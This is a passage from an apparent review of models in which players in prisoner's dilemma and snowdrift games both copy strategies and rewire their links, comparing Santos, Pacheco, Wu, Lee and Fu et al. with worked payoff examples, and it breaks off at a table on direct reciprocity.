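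The snowdrift game provides a test of this explanation. Its payoffs are T > R > S > P, so a player facing a defector does better by cooperating, and a minority of cooperators can survive without any rewiring. If hubs form because many players compete for a few cooperators, they should appear in this game even when W is small, and they did. At low W, the most unequal networks came from snowdrift games with high temptation, where a few cooperators persisted. At W = 4, the most unequal networks came from the hardest prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators only just win.

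Santos and colleagues also point out that their networks resemble real social networks. At W = 0.5, the number of partners per player varied around a typical value, and at W above 3, a few players had far more partners than the rest. Real networks range between these two patterns. The resemblance makes the model more plausible, but it is weak evidence that real networks formed this way, because many other processes also produce a few well-connected people.

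### Being copied more often

Cooperators with many partners have an advantage that does not depend on what they earn. In a strategy update, a random player considers copying a random partner, so a player with many partners is more often the one who might be copied than the one who might copy.

At β = 0.005, having more partners can outweigh earning less. Consider a cooperator with 36 partners linked to a defector with 30, where half of each player's partners cooperate. The cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 30. When the defector updates, it compares itself with this cooperator with probability 1/30 and then copies it with probability 0.46, which gives an overall probability of 0.0154. When the cooperator updates, it compares itself with this defector with probability 1/36 and then copies it with probability 0.54, which gives 0.0149. The cooperator is therefore slightly more likely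 to spread its strategy along this link, despite earning 30 points less, because it has six more partners.

*Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma* (Takesue, 2017) tested how much the direction of copying matters. The 1,000 players had an average of eight partners each and played the weak prisoner's dilemma. Only links between two defectors could move. Under the usual rule, a random player considers copying a random partner. Takesue compared this with a reversed rule, in which the random partner considers copying the player, and a neutral rule, which picks a random link and then randomly decides which of the two players may copy the other.

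The three rules gave the same results when links were fixed and all players had the same number of partners. With rewiring, cooperation survived the widest range of temptation under the usual rule and the narrowest under the reversed one. At T = 1.3 rewiring did not help cooperators at all under the reversed rule, and at T = 1.05 frequent rewiring harmed them. Takesue then set β to zero, so payoffs did not influence copying. A little rewiring still let cooperators take over under the usual rule. Defectors had the advantage under the reversed rule, and neither strategy had an advantage under the neutral rule.

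The 2006 model uses the usual rule and a very small β, and Takesue infers that the direction of copying contributed to its results. Weak selection may therefore help cooperators partly because they are copied for being well connected, while their low payoffs do little to stop others from copying them. *Selection pressure transforms the nature of social dilemmas in adaptive networks* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for a related model, in which changes in who can copy whom mattered most under weak selection and little under strong selection.

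Takesue's results also suggest that the effect of β may reverse. At T = 1.3, cooperators did best under the usual rule when selection was either weak or strong, and worst in between. Strong selection helped because well-connected cooperators earned more in total than the defectors around them, and a high β made their neighbours more likely to copy them. Cooperators can outearn defectors more easily in the weak prisoner's dilemma, where being exploited doesn't reduce their total payoff, so the same reversal may not occur at S = −1.

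Even so, rewiring can help cooperators who have no such advantage in copying. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied active linking, in which links form and break at rates that depend on the two players' strategies. In their main copying rule, one of the two players always copies the other, with odds that depend only on their payoffs and not on which player the simulation picked first. They also divided each player's payoff by its number of partners, which removes the extra income of hubs. Cooperation still took hold when links changed quickly and enough players cooperated at the start, although it was slightly harder to maintain than with summed payoffs. It survived over a smaller range of conditions when links between cooperators broke more easily than links between defectors.

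Yoshino and Masuda found one clear exception, birth-death updating, under which cooperation was difficult to achieve even with fast linking. Their simulations had only 100 players and changed links differently from the 2006 model, so they don't establish how that model would behave with averaged payoffs. But they make it unlikely that the 2006 result comes entirely from hubs being copied more often.

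### What the players can see and do

Players in the 2006 model always know whether a partner cooperates or defects. This assumption is more plausible because each player treats all its partners alike, so one interaction reveals its strategy. In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, players instead judge each link by a level of trust that builds up through experience, and find new partners through the partners they trust most. Santos and colleagues have a dissatisfied player seek a new partner among the neighbours of someone it has just found to be a defector, which is a less obvious place to look.

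*A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (2009) assumes no such knowledge. Any link may break, regardless of which players it connects, and the player whose strategy earns more on average is more likely to keep the link and receive a random new partner. In simulations of the snowdrift game, the population could cycle between cooperation and defection instead of settling. Because the game is different, this is not a direct test of the 2006 result, but it shows that frequent rewiring does not always lead cooperators to take over permanently.

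The model also lets players change partners without any loss. They spend no time searching, keep each link until they find a replacement, and give up no payoff to start a new relationship. If switching took time or reduced payoffs, both types would suffer, and the overall effect is hard to guess. Cooperators would find it harder to escape, but defectors would suffer these losses repeatedly, since even the cooperators they find are always trying to leave them. The contest over each link may make the model harder on cooperators than real life is, because a defector with a high payoff can prevent a cooperator from leaving, whereas people can often end a relationship without the other person's agreement.

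Selection is weak for most players, but Perc and Szolnoki note that the same intensity of selection affects players differently when they have unequal numbers of partners. At β = 0.005, a defector who earns 30 copies a cooperating hub who earns 100 with probability 0.59, whereas with a gap of 30 points the probability is only 0.54. Selection is therefore stronger around the hubs than the low β suggests. If people respond more strongly to payoffs than this, the critical W would be above 4 in the range that Santos and colleagues explored.

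The population size is also fixed, and Santos and colleagues name changing population sizes as an open problem. They report that their results hold above 500 players. Chance affects smaller groups more, so the outcome there may be less predictable.

Finally, players change strategy only by copying, so no new defector can appear once the last one has gone, and the run counts as a success for cooperation. The simulations don't test whether the cooperative population could resist a newcomer. A single defector with 30 cooperating partners would earn 60 points, twice as much as a cooperator in the same position, until those partners began to leave. Whether they would leave before they copied the defector depends again on the speed of rewiring, and on how many partners the defector has.

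## How rewiring changes the game being played (2006–2017)

Simulations can locate the speed of rewiring at which cooperators begin to win, but they don't give a formula for it. Also in 2006, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak analysed a simpler model mathematically in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*. They showed that if links change much faster than strategies, players earn on average what they would if everyone met everyone and played a different game, which need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

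### Links that form and break

In Pacheco and colleagues' active linking model, each type of player has a propensity to seek links, α, and two unlinked players form a link at a rate equal to the product of their propensities. A link breaks at a rate γ that depends on whether it joins two cooperators (CC), a cooperator and a defector (CD), or two defectors (DD). The total number of links varies because links appear and disappear instead of moving from one partner to another.

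Let N_ij be the number of possible pairs of a given type and X_ij the number of those pairs that currently have a link. Then

dX_ij/dt = α_i α_j (N_ij − X_ij) − γ_ij X_ij.

The first term counts new links among the unlinked pairs, and the second counts links that break. The two balance when the share of pairs with a link is

φ_ij = α_i α_j / (α_i α_j + γ_ij).

If links reach this balance before anyone changes strategy, a player is linked to another player of a given type with probability φ, so its average payoff from that player is the ordinary payoff multiplied by φ. The rescaled payoffs in the donation game are as follows.

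| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (b − c)φ_CC | −cφ_CD |
| Defect | bφ_CD | 0 |

The share of linked defector pairs, φ_DD, drops out because two defectors earn nothing from each other.

To update strategies, the model draws two players from the whole population, whether or not they are linked, and one player's strategy replaces the other's according to the Fermi rule. The network therefore affects what players earn but not whom they copy. This removes the advantage of being copied more often, which complicates the results of Santos and colleagues.

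### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

Against a defector, defecting is still better, since 0 is more than −cφ_CD. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now better if (b − c)φ_CC is greater than bφ_CD. Pacheco and colleagues measure the difference between the two kinds of link by

r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC,

the assortment. It is 0 if cooperators are as likely to have links to defectors as to each other, and 1 if they have no links to defectors at all. Since φ_CD/φ_CC = 1 − r, the condition simplifies to b − c > b(1 − r), or

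r > c/b.

When this holds, each strategy does best against itself, which makes the game a coordination game. Cooperators earn more than defectors if they are common enough and less if they are rare. The fraction of cooperators at which the two strategies earn the same is

(1 − r)c / [r(b − c)].

A population above this fraction tends towards full cooperation, and one below it tends towards full defection.

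The paper's main example has b = 1 and c = 0.5. Both types have a linking propensity of 0.4, so unlinked players form links at a rate of 0.16. Links break at rates of 0.1 (CC), 0.8 (CD) and 0.32 (DD). The shares of pairs with a link are then 0.16/0.26 ≈ 0.615 for two cooperators, 0.16/0.96 ≈ 0.167 for a mixed pair and 0.16/0.48 ≈ 0.333 for two defectors. This gives r ≈ 0.73, well above c/b = 0.5. The rescaled payoffs are:

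| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.308 | −0.083 |
| Defect | 0.167 | 0 |

The two strategies earn the same when about 37% of players cooperate (the paper gives the figure as about 35%).

Defectors still earn more from each partner, but they have fewer partners. In a population of 99 cooperators and one defector, the defector is linked to 16 or 17 cooperators and earns 16.5. Each cooperator has about 60 cooperating partners and earns about 30. If everyone were linked to everyone else, the defector would earn 99 and each cooperator 48.5.

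The extra partners matter because payoffs are summed over links. If payoffs were averaged instead, the lone defector would earn 1 per link and the cooperators about 0.5, so full cooperation would not be stable. Cooperators would still have a better mix of partners. When half the population cooperates, nearly four fifths of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with a third of a defector's. In this example, cooperators would still average slightly less per link than defectors, about 0.28 against 0.34, but they would average more if the cost of cooperating were lower. The better mix of partners may help explain how cooperation survived averaged payoffs in Yoshino and Masuda's simulations.

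### A lone cooperator still fails

The change of game helps cooperators when they are already numerous. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors has links to about 16 of them and earns about −8, while the defectors earn 0.17 on average. Assortment doesn't help it, because there is no other cooperator to link to.

With a population of 100 and β = 0.1, as in the paper's example, the rescaled payoffs give cooperators the following chances of eventually taking over.

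| Cooperators at the start | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 in 100 million |
| 20 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.96 |

By the standard behind the rule b/c > z, fast linking does not favour cooperation here, because a lone cooperator would need a chance above 0.01 of taking over the population. The condition r > c/b therefore means that cooperation can last once it is established, but it does not explain how cooperation starts.

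Pacheco and colleagues note that r > c/b has the same form as Hamilton's rule, the principle that selection favours helping a relative if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. In both cases, help has to reach other helpers more often than it would by chance. Among relatives, this happens even when helpers are rare, because a rare helper's siblings are likely to have inherited the same tendency. In active linking, however, rare cooperators have few other cooperators to link to, so satisfying the inequality does less to help cooperation.

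Fast linking helps cooperators more in the snowdrift game, where a minority of them can survive without it. Pacheco and colleagues use a version in which two cooperators share the cost, so each earns b − c/2, while a cooperator facing a defector earns b − c. Once r > c/(2b), cooperating becomes the better choice against both cooperators and defectors, and a single cooperator can take over the population. This threshold is half the assortment that the prisoner's dilemma requires.

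### Too many links, again

The rates at which links break are assumptions of the model, but Pacheco and colleagues also tried deriving them from payoffs. They made each link last in proportion to the average payoff its two players earn from it. Two cooperators earn b − c each. A cooperator and a defector average half of that, so their link lasts half as long. Two defectors earn nothing, so their link ends at once.

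This seemingly natural rule is not enough when b/c = 2. Write θ for the lifetime of a CC link multiplied by the rate at which such links form. The assortment is then r = 1/(2 + θ), so cooperation can be stable only if b/c > 2 + θ. If mixed links instead last 1/p as long as CC links, the assortment is

r = (p − 1)/(p + θ).

In the main example, where p = 8 and θ = 1.6, players abandon defectors much faster than they would if the rate were simply proportional to payoffs.

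The formula also shows that forming links too eagerly can undo cooperation. If both types raise their linking propensity from 0.4 to 1 and links break at the same rates as before, θ rises to 10 and r falls to 0.39. This is below c/b, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Players replace broken links so quickly that 56% of mixed pairs are linked at any time. As the propensity rises further, the network approaches one in which everyone meets everyone. Having too many partners therefore also hurts cooperators here, though for a different reason than on fixed networks.

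### How fast is fast enough?

The formulas assume that links settle completely between strategy updates. Pacheco and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating 100 players, half of them cooperators, who all started with links to one another. They ran 100 simulations for each ratio of linking speed to strategy-update speed and counted how many ended in full cooperation. The results matched the rescaled game when linking was fast, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperators lose, when linking was very slow.

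Where the change happens is less certain, because the paper's main text and figure caption are inconsistent. T_a is the characteristic time of linking and T_s is that of strategy updates, so T_s/T_a is large when linking is fast. In the main text, the results depart from both predictions only when T_s/T_a is between 0.01 and 0.1. The caption gives the same range for the inverse ratio, T_a/T_s. If the main text is right, the fast-linking formula still works when there are ten strategy steps for every linking step. If the caption is right, it works only when there are more than 100 linking steps for every strategy step, a requirement 1,000 times stricter.

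The main text is probably correct. The simulations varied T_s/T_a, and Pacheco and colleagues emphasise that the formula works over a much wider range than expected, which would be odd if it needed hundredfold faster linking. The position of the change also depends on β. Neither version translates directly into the critical W of Santos and colleagues, because here every player can change strategy in a single strategy step.

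Other researchers have since found that relative speed also matters in models built quite differently. In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, for example, artificial agents learn both how to act and whom to link to.

### Keeping the number of links constant

In active linking, a player's number of partners grows with the population. In the main example, a cooperator has about 60 partners if all 100 players cooperate, and would have about 600 in a population of 1,000 cooperators. In *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (2010), Wu, Zhou and colleagues kept the total number of links fixed, as Santos and colleagues did in their simulations, and modelled each link's history as a random process.

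The payoffs are R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + u and P = u, where u lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a player gains by defecting. In each linking event, the simulation picks a random link, which breaks with probability k_CC, k_CD or k_DD, depending on the strategies of the two players it joins. If it breaks, one of the two, chosen at random, makes a new link to a random member of the population who is not already a partner. Players don't have to be rational or well informed, and they sometimes keep a defector or leave a cooperator.

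A CC link becomes a mixed link if it breaks and the player who keeps it finds a defector. A mixed link becomes a CC link if it breaks, the cooperator is the one who keeps it, and the cooperator then finds another cooperator. When these two flows balance, a defector has on average k_CC/k_CD times as many cooperating partners as a cooperator has. Suppose now that almost everyone cooperates. A defector earns 1 + u from each partner and a cooperator earns 1, so cooperators earn more in total if (1 + u)k_CC/k_CD is less than 1. Rearranged, this is the rule that Wu and colleagues derive:

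u < (k_CD − k_CC)/k_CC.

In one of their examples, u = 0.5, k_CC = 0.35 and k_CD = 0.6. A defector has 0.58 times as many cooperating partners as a cooperator and earns 1.5 times as much from each, so it earns about 0.88 times as much overall. For cooperation to be stable at this u, mixed links must be more than 1.5 times as likely to break as links between cooperators, and here they are about 1.7 times as likely.

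The payoffs make this easier than it would be in the donation game. They equal the payoffs of a donation game with b = 1 and c = u, with u added to each. On a fixed network where everyone has the same number of partners, adding u would change nothing, since everyone would gain equally. Here cooperators have more partners, so they gain more. Without the added u, a cooperator in the example would earn 0.5 per cooperating partner and a defector would earn 1, so the defector would be ahead even with only 0.58 times as many cooperating partners.

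As in active linking, the game becomes a coordination game, so cooperators must also start above a threshold. Wu and colleagues calculate this as

k_CC k_CD u / [k_DD(k_CD − k_CC(1 + u)) + k_CC k_CD u].

The threshold falls as k_DD rises. In the example, cooperators must start above 93% if k_DD = 0.1, but above 61% if k_DD = 0.9. Wu and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since defectors who leave each other quickly are free to look for cooperators to exploit. They explain it by the unequal numbers of partners that this search produces. But their formula uses only average payoffs, and there the reason is simpler. Defectors earn u from each link with another defector, and they have fewer of these links if they break quickly. With P = 0, as in the donation game, k_DD would not affect the threshold.

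Wu and colleagues checked the rule in simulations with 100 players, an average of four partners each, and 99 linking events for every strategy update. With strong selection (β = 10), cooperation was rare where the rule predicted defection and possible where the rule allowed it. As expected, the results no longer matched the rule when strategy updates were more frequent, because the links didn't have time to settle.

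The rule also failed under weak selection, even though linking was fast. Almost everyone ended up cooperating in a region where it predicted little cooperation. Wu and colleagues attribute the error to the small population and to their use of population-wide averages instead of each player's actual surroundings. Takesue's later work suggests another cause. In the simulations, players copy well-connected partners more often, which the formula leaves out. Cooperators have more partners whenever links between them last longer than other links, so under weak selection this advantage would push the results toward the higher cooperation that Wu and colleagues observed.

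### Tracking each player's surroundings

Both analyses need fast linking because they treat all players of the same type as having average surroundings. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (2017), Lee, Malik and Mucha dropped fast linking and kept more detail about the network. They studied the partner-switching model of Fu, Wu and Wang with the payoffs that Wu and colleagues used.

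Each step picks a random link between a cooperator and a defector. Either one player copies the other under the Fermi rule, or the cooperator drops the defector and links to another random player. The process stops when no such links remain. The simulations started with 1,000 players on a random network, with an average of ten partners each and usually half of them cooperating. Selection was very strong (β = 30), so the player who earned less nearly always copied the other.

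The simplest equations for such a model come from a pair approximation, which tracks the number of cooperators and the numbers of CC, CD and DD links. It assumes that every cooperator earns the average for cooperators and every defector the average for defectors. Lee and colleagues compared this with approximate master equations, which track how many cooperators, and how many defectors, have each combination of total partners and defecting partners. Allowing up to 50 partners per player requires 5,202 equations, which a computer solves numerically.

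A player's payoff depends on its partners' strategies, but whether it copies a partner also depends on that partner's payoff, which in turn depends on the strategies of the partner's own partners. The equations do not track those partners individually, so Lee and colleagues estimated their strategies from averages.

Cooperation declined slightly as u rose and then collapsed. Cooperators disappeared near u = 0.6 with nine rewirings per strategy update, and near u = 0.2 with one rewiring per update. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two values, but its other results contradict that.) Both approximations reproduced this pattern and worked well far from the collapse. Closer to it, they compared with the simulations as follows.

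| u | Rewirings per strategy update | Simulations | Pair approximation | Approximate master equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 | cooperators survive | cooperators die out | cooperators survive |
| 0.5 | 9 | cooperators survive | cooperators die out | cooperators die out |

In both rows, the mistaken prediction underestimates cooperation. A likely reason is that averages leave out the best-connected cooperators, whom defectors are almost certain to copy at β = 30. The pair approximation ignores all differences in the number of partners. The approximate master equations include a player's own number of partners but average over how many partners its partners have, so they make a smaller error of the same kind.

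As in a coordination game, the outcome depended on the starting population. When Lee and colleagues started with more defectors, the final share of cooperators fell gradually and then dropped suddenly to zero. Their players copied only their partners and had ten partners on average, so the need for a large enough initial group of cooperators does not come only from the assumptions behind active linking.

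### When links change too fast for anyone to copy

Wu and colleagues' formula gives no threshold for this model because only mixed links break, so k_CC and k_DD are both 0 and the formula reduces to 0 divided by 0. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the share of cooperators approached its starting value of 50% as rewiring became very fast, because cooperators left defectors before many players could copy anyone.

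Wu and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that every kind of link sometimes breaks, which keeps creating new mixed links. It can't arise in active linking because players can copy anyone in the population. Fast rewiring therefore leads to full cooperation only if defectors can still observe and copy cooperators who refuse to deal with them. In Lee and colleagues' simulations at u = 0.2, the share of cooperators rose above 50% as strategy updates became more frequent, then fell to zero when these updates made up about 40% of events.

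Lee and colleagues also studied a version in which defectors could leave each other. Defectors looking for new partners formed more links with cooperators, which gave cooperators more partners and defectors more chances to copy them. Cooperation was slightly higher when rewiring was fast. When rewiring was slower, defectors took over before the extra partners could help cooperators.

The larger difference was in which players ended up with links. On the starting network, a quarter of links join two cooperators, half are mixed, and a quarter join two defectors. If only cooperators can leave and nobody changes strategy, every mixed link is eventually replaced by one between two cooperators, so three quarters of links join cooperators and a quarter still join defectors. If defectors can also leave each other, all links end up between cooperators. With u = 0.5, this raises the total payoff per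 link from 1.75 to 2, but the defectors, who are half the population, have no partners and earn nothing.

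## The n-round model, in which players drop their worst partner (2007)

The formulas for active linking assume that links settle long before anyone changes strategy. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2007) simulated the opposite case in *Promotion of cooperation induced by the interplay between structure and game dynamics*. Every player has several chances to copy a partner's strategy before anyone can leave a partner, and often only some players may then leave. The researchers argue that people change partners slowly because keeping and replacing relationships takes effort, although the model deducts nothing from a player's payoff for switching.

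### The rules

The players play the weak prisoner's dilemma (R = 1, P = S = 0, and T between 1 and 2) on a network with a fixed number of links. In any one round, a player either cooperates with all its partners or defects against all of them. One cycle has five steps:

1. Every player plays all its partners and adds up its payoffs.
2. Every player picks one partner at random and copies that partner's strategy with the probability given by the Fermi rule. All players do this at the same time.
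3. Every player records which of its partners defected in the round.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the players have played n rounds.
5. The simulation picks m players at random, one after another. Each of them drops the partner who defected most often during the n rounds (a random one, if several are level) and links to a random partner of the player it dropped. A player whose partners never defected changes nothing.

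A player with only one link cannot lose it. The cycle repeats until everyone has the same strategy or 100,000 generations have passed.

Players cannot stop a partner from dropping them. In the model of Santos and colleagues, a defector with a high payoff can often stop a cooperator from leaving, but in the n-round model payoffs do not affect rewiring. Perc and Szolnoki therefore group the n-round model with active linking, where only the players' strategies determine how long a link lasts. Cooperators and defectors follow the same rule for dropping partners, so defectors also leave other defectors to look for someone to exploit.

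Players judge their partners by past behavior rather than current strategy. A player who has just started cooperating can therefore lose a link because of earlier defections, which never happens to a cooperator in the 2006 model. A player who has just started defecting may keep all its partners for a while.

### One cycle with six players

The network below is an invented example with n = 2, m = 2, T = 1.5 and β = 50. No player is named C or D, because those letters stand for the two strategies elsewhere.

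| Player | Partners | Round 1 | Payoff | Round 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E, F | cooperates | 2 | cooperates | 2 |
| B | A, G, H | defects | 3 | defects | 3 |
| E | A, F, H | cooperates | 2 | cooperates | 3 |
| F | A, E, G | cooperates | 3 | cooperates | 2 |
| G | B, F | cooperates | 1 | defects | 1.5 |
| H | B, E | defects | 1.5 | cooperates | 1 |

After round 1, G compares itself with B, who earned 2 points more, and becomes a defector. H compares itself with E, who earned half a point more, and becomes a cooperator. At β = 50 both changes are practically certain. The other four players happen to pick partners who share their strategy, and all six players do so after round 2, so there are no other changes.

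The simulation then picks A and E to rewire. A drops B, the only one of its partners who has defected, and draws H from B's other partners. A benefits because H now cooperates.

E's only partner who has ever defected is H, who did so in round 1. E therefore drops H as well, even though H has since become a cooperator. H's other partners are now A and B, and E already has a link to A, so the new link goes to B, who defects. This replaces a cooperator with a defector and returns the number of links between cooperators to four, where it was before A moved.

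If the record had covered only the latest round, E would have kept H. A was lucky not to compare itself with B after round 2, because it would then have copied B's defection before it had the chance to leave.

### A typical run

Fu and colleagues describe one run in detail, with 10,000 players, z = 8, T = 1.2, n = 6, m = 100 and β = 50. At the start, half the players cooperated and everyone had the same number of partners. Cooperation fell at first, then gradually rose to 100%.

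Cooperation falls early on because defectors earn more at first, and at β = 50 players nearly always copy whoever earned more. With half of its eight partners cooperating, a cooperator earns 4 and a defector earns 4.8. To earn more than a defector, a cooperator needs more than T times as many cooperating partners. This is not a large advantage at T = 1.2, where a cooperator with ten cooperating partners earns 10 and a defector with eight earns 9.6.

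Rewiring can provide the extra partners, because the links that defectors lose tend to go to well-connected players, as in the 2006 model. The variance in the number of partners rose during the run, and by the end a few players had far more partners than the rest. Links between cooperators became more common and links between defectors much rarer.

The hubs were linked mostly to players with few partners, probably because the simulation picks players to rewire regardless of how many partners they have. Most of those it picks have few, and their new links tend to go to hubs. Takesue found the same pattern alongside cooperation in the related model where only links between two defectors could move. On the fixed networks of Santos and colleagues, cooperation was strongest when hubs were linked to one another, but this run reached full cooperation without such a tendency.

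Links changed very slowly compared with strategies. The network had 40,000 links, and each rewiring phase could move at most 100 of them. In 100 cycles, an average player had one chance to rewire and 600 chances to copy a partner. Cooperators still won, which is striking, but this was only one run, and the researchers report no comparison with fixed links at the same settings. The run shows how cooperators can take over, but not how often they do or how much of their success comes from rewiring.

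### What changes the amount of rewiring needed

The other simulations compared different amounts of rewiring. They used 1,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, and 100 runs for each combination of settings. Fu and colleagues measured how many runs ended with everyone cooperating. In the first three rows of the table, cooperators took over once m rose above a critical value.

| What varied | Values | Other settings | Result |
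|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation T | 1.2, 1.6, 1.9 | z = 4, n = 6, β = 0.01 | critical m rises with T |
| Average degree z | 4, 8, 16 | T = 1.2, n = 6, β = 0.01 | critical m rises with z |
| Intensity of selection β | 0.01, 0.06, 0.1 | T = 1.2, z = 4, n = 6 | critical m rises with β |
| Number of rounds n | a range of values | T = 1.2, z = 4, m = 200, β = 0.01 | cooperators vanish above a critical n |

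The effects of T, z and β are in the same direction as in the 2006 simulations. The effect of z arises partly because each chosen player replaces only one link, so a phase with m = 200 can move 10% of the links at z = 4 but only 2.5% at z = 16.

Fu and colleagues conclude that rewiring lets cooperators prevail even in highly connected networks. Their evidence extends to 16 partners, at the lowest temptation they tried and in a game where an exploited cooperator loses nothing. Santos and colleagues had already gone further, with up to 40 partners and a penalty for being exploited.

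Most of these simulations also used such weak selection that copying was almost random. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have four partners, two of them cooperators, at T = 1.2. The cooperator earns 2 and the defector 2.4. If the cooperator compares its payoff with the defector's at β = 0.01, it copies the defector with probability 0.501. The defector, making the same comparison, copies the cooperator with probability 0.499.

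Because payoffs matter so little here, being copied more often can again outweigh earning less. Players also have so few partners that one more makes a large difference. If the cooperator has a fifth partner, who defects, cooperation is about 25% more likely than defection to spread along the link (0.125 per round against 0.100).

Takesue lists the n-round model among those in which this advantage probably helped cooperators succeed under weak selection. Everyone updates at once in the n-round model, unlike in Takesue's main version, but Takesue also tested simultaneous updating. In that test, with rewiring, cooperation again did best when a random player considered copying a random partner, as players do in the n-round model.

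This advantage depends on rewiring, which moves links away from defectors, so that the players with many partners tend to be cooperators. When Takesue used fixed networks with unequal numbers of partners and set β to zero, about half the players cooperated on average, whichever direction copying took. Hubs gave no advantage there because defectors were as likely as cooperators to occupy them.

The critical m increased with β between 0.01 and 0.1, but this trend may not continue under stronger selection. At β = 50, the typical run reached full cooperation even though only 1% of the players could rewire in each phase. That run had more players and more partners per player than the simulations that varied β, so it does not show whether cooperators in the n-round model do worst at intermediate values of β, as they did in Takesue's model.

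### One chance to rewire for every 30 strategy updates

With 1,000 players and n = 6, each cycle contains 6,000 strategy updates. If m = 200, the players get 200 chances to rewire, or one for every 30 updates. Even if all 1,000 players could rewire, there would be only one chance for every six updates. Cooperators took over above the critical m in these simulations, so they did not need more frequent chances to rewire.

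Comparing this model's value of W with that of Santos and colleagues is misleading, because rewiring events and strategy updates both have different effects in the two models. One chance to rewire per 30 strategy updates would give W = 0.03, more than 100 times lower than the critical value of about 4 that Santos and colleagues found at z = 30.

Rewiring events have more effect in the n-round model than in the 2006 model, where many of them change nothing. Suppose that 10% of players are defectors, scattered at random. About 18% of links then join a cooperator and a defector, and 1% join two defectors. If cooperators win half of their contests, only about 10% of rewiring events in the 2006 model move a link. In the n-round model, the chosen player looks for the worst of all its partners, and its decision always takes effect. The chance that at least one partner currently defects is 34% for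 a player with four partners and 81% for a player with 16. Counting partners who defected earlier in the cycle raises these figures.

A network of 1,000 players also has only 2,000 links at z = 4, compared with 15,000 at z = 30, so the same number of moves changes a much larger share of the links at z = 4.

The difference in strategy updates is larger still. In the earlier example with 30 partners each, the exponent in the Fermi rule is 0.15. In the n-round example with four partners, the payoff gap is 0.4 points and β is 0.01, so the exponent is 0.004. Each comparison favours defection nearly 40 times less strongly, so cooperators can withstand many more comparisons between chances to rewire.

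The order of events also matters. In the 2006 model, a player may get to leave a defector after any strategy update, but in the n-round model nobody can leave until everyone has had n chances to copy. Fu and colleagues consider the n-round order more plausible, since people often react to a partner after a series of dealings. The difference in order would make the two ratios hard to convert into each other even if the game and the number of partners were the same. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) also notes that the precise results of such models depend on their rules as well as on relative speed.

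### What n measures

In Fu and colleagues' n-round prisoner's dilemma, the record of past rounds only influences which partner a player leaves. Players never adjust their moves to what a partner did before, although the name suggests a repeated game in which they could. A cooperator exploited by the same defector for six rounds keeps cooperating, unless it happens to copy a defector, in which case it defects against everyone.

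Memory has a different role in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), which includes players whose next move depends on how often the other player cooperated in the last n rounds. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that longer memory promotes cooperation among players who respond to past moves, at least when the game continues indefinitely and nobody makes errors. But in the n-round model, cooperators disappear when n is too large.

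These results are compatible because n in the 2007 model sets both how many rounds the record covers and how many times everyone may copy a partner before anyone can leave. Fu and colleagues treat n mainly as the time scale of strategy change and attribute the loss of cooperation to the extra copying. Raising n from 6 to 12 while keeping m at 200 reduces rewiring from one chance per 30 strategy updates to one per 60. Defectors, whose payoffs are slightly higher, then have twice as many chances to be copied between rewiring phases.

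More copying probably also weakens the advantage that cooperators get from having more partners. If half of a player's partners use the other strategy and copying is nearly random, the player picks one of those partners half the time and copies it half the time, so it changes strategy with probability about 1/4 each round. A cooperator that gains partners through rewiring may well become a defector before it can gain more.

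Such frequent changes also make a long record less useful. If a partner changes strategy with probability 1/4 in every round, its behaviour one round ago matches its current strategy 75% of the time, but its behaviour six rounds ago matches only 51%. The record gives every round equal weight, so a partner who defected three times and then cooperated three times has the same count as one who did the reverse, although the second is more likely to defect next. A longer record could therefore lead players to drop the wrong partners, as E did in the example, even without extra copying.

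It could also help them. A partner surrounded by defectors may cooperate now and then but will keep returning to defection, and players can see this better over several rounds than in one. Under stronger selection, players who earn more than most of their partners rarely change strategy, so old information about them stays accurate for longer.

Fu and colleagues present the record as a strength of the model because it lets players inspect their partners over several rounds and punish the worst one. But they never vary the record's length separately from the amount of copying, so their results don't show whether the record helps. One test would be to keep n = 6 and m = 200 and let players count only the last round, or the last 12. Raising both to n = 12 and m = 400 would keep one chance to rewire per 30 strategy updates, but it would not isolate the effect of a longer record, because players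 would also wait longer before anyone could leave.

Other models keep a record of partners' behavior that is easier to separate from the timing of rewiring. In *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (2009), each link has a strength that reflects how much the partner has contributed over several rounds. A running measure like this can carry over from one change of partners to the next, instead of covering only the rounds between them. Players are less likely to cut strong links, and the partner can object to being dropped.

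Fu and Wang simplified the partner-switching model they published with Wu in 2009 by leaving out the record. Changing the speed of rewiring in that model does not change what players know about each other, so record length cannot explain why cooperation did best at an intermediate speed.

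## Repeated games in which players remember and may leave (2008–2026)

In the n-round model, players use their count of past defections only to decide whom to leave. In the models below, players also use what they remember to decide how to act, so a player may cooperate with one partner while defecting against another. Players can respond to a defector by defecting in return, but then they keep a partner who brings them nothing. They can also leave, but this frees the defector to find a new victim.

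### Direct reciprocity

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between players who meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past moves. Its best-known strategy is tit for tat. Suppose two players play the donation game, and after each round another follows with probability δ. They play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. Against a player who always defects, a tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round, and then both defect and earn nothing. The average total payoffs are as follows:

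| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | (b − c)/(1 − δ) | −c |
| Always defect | b | 0 |

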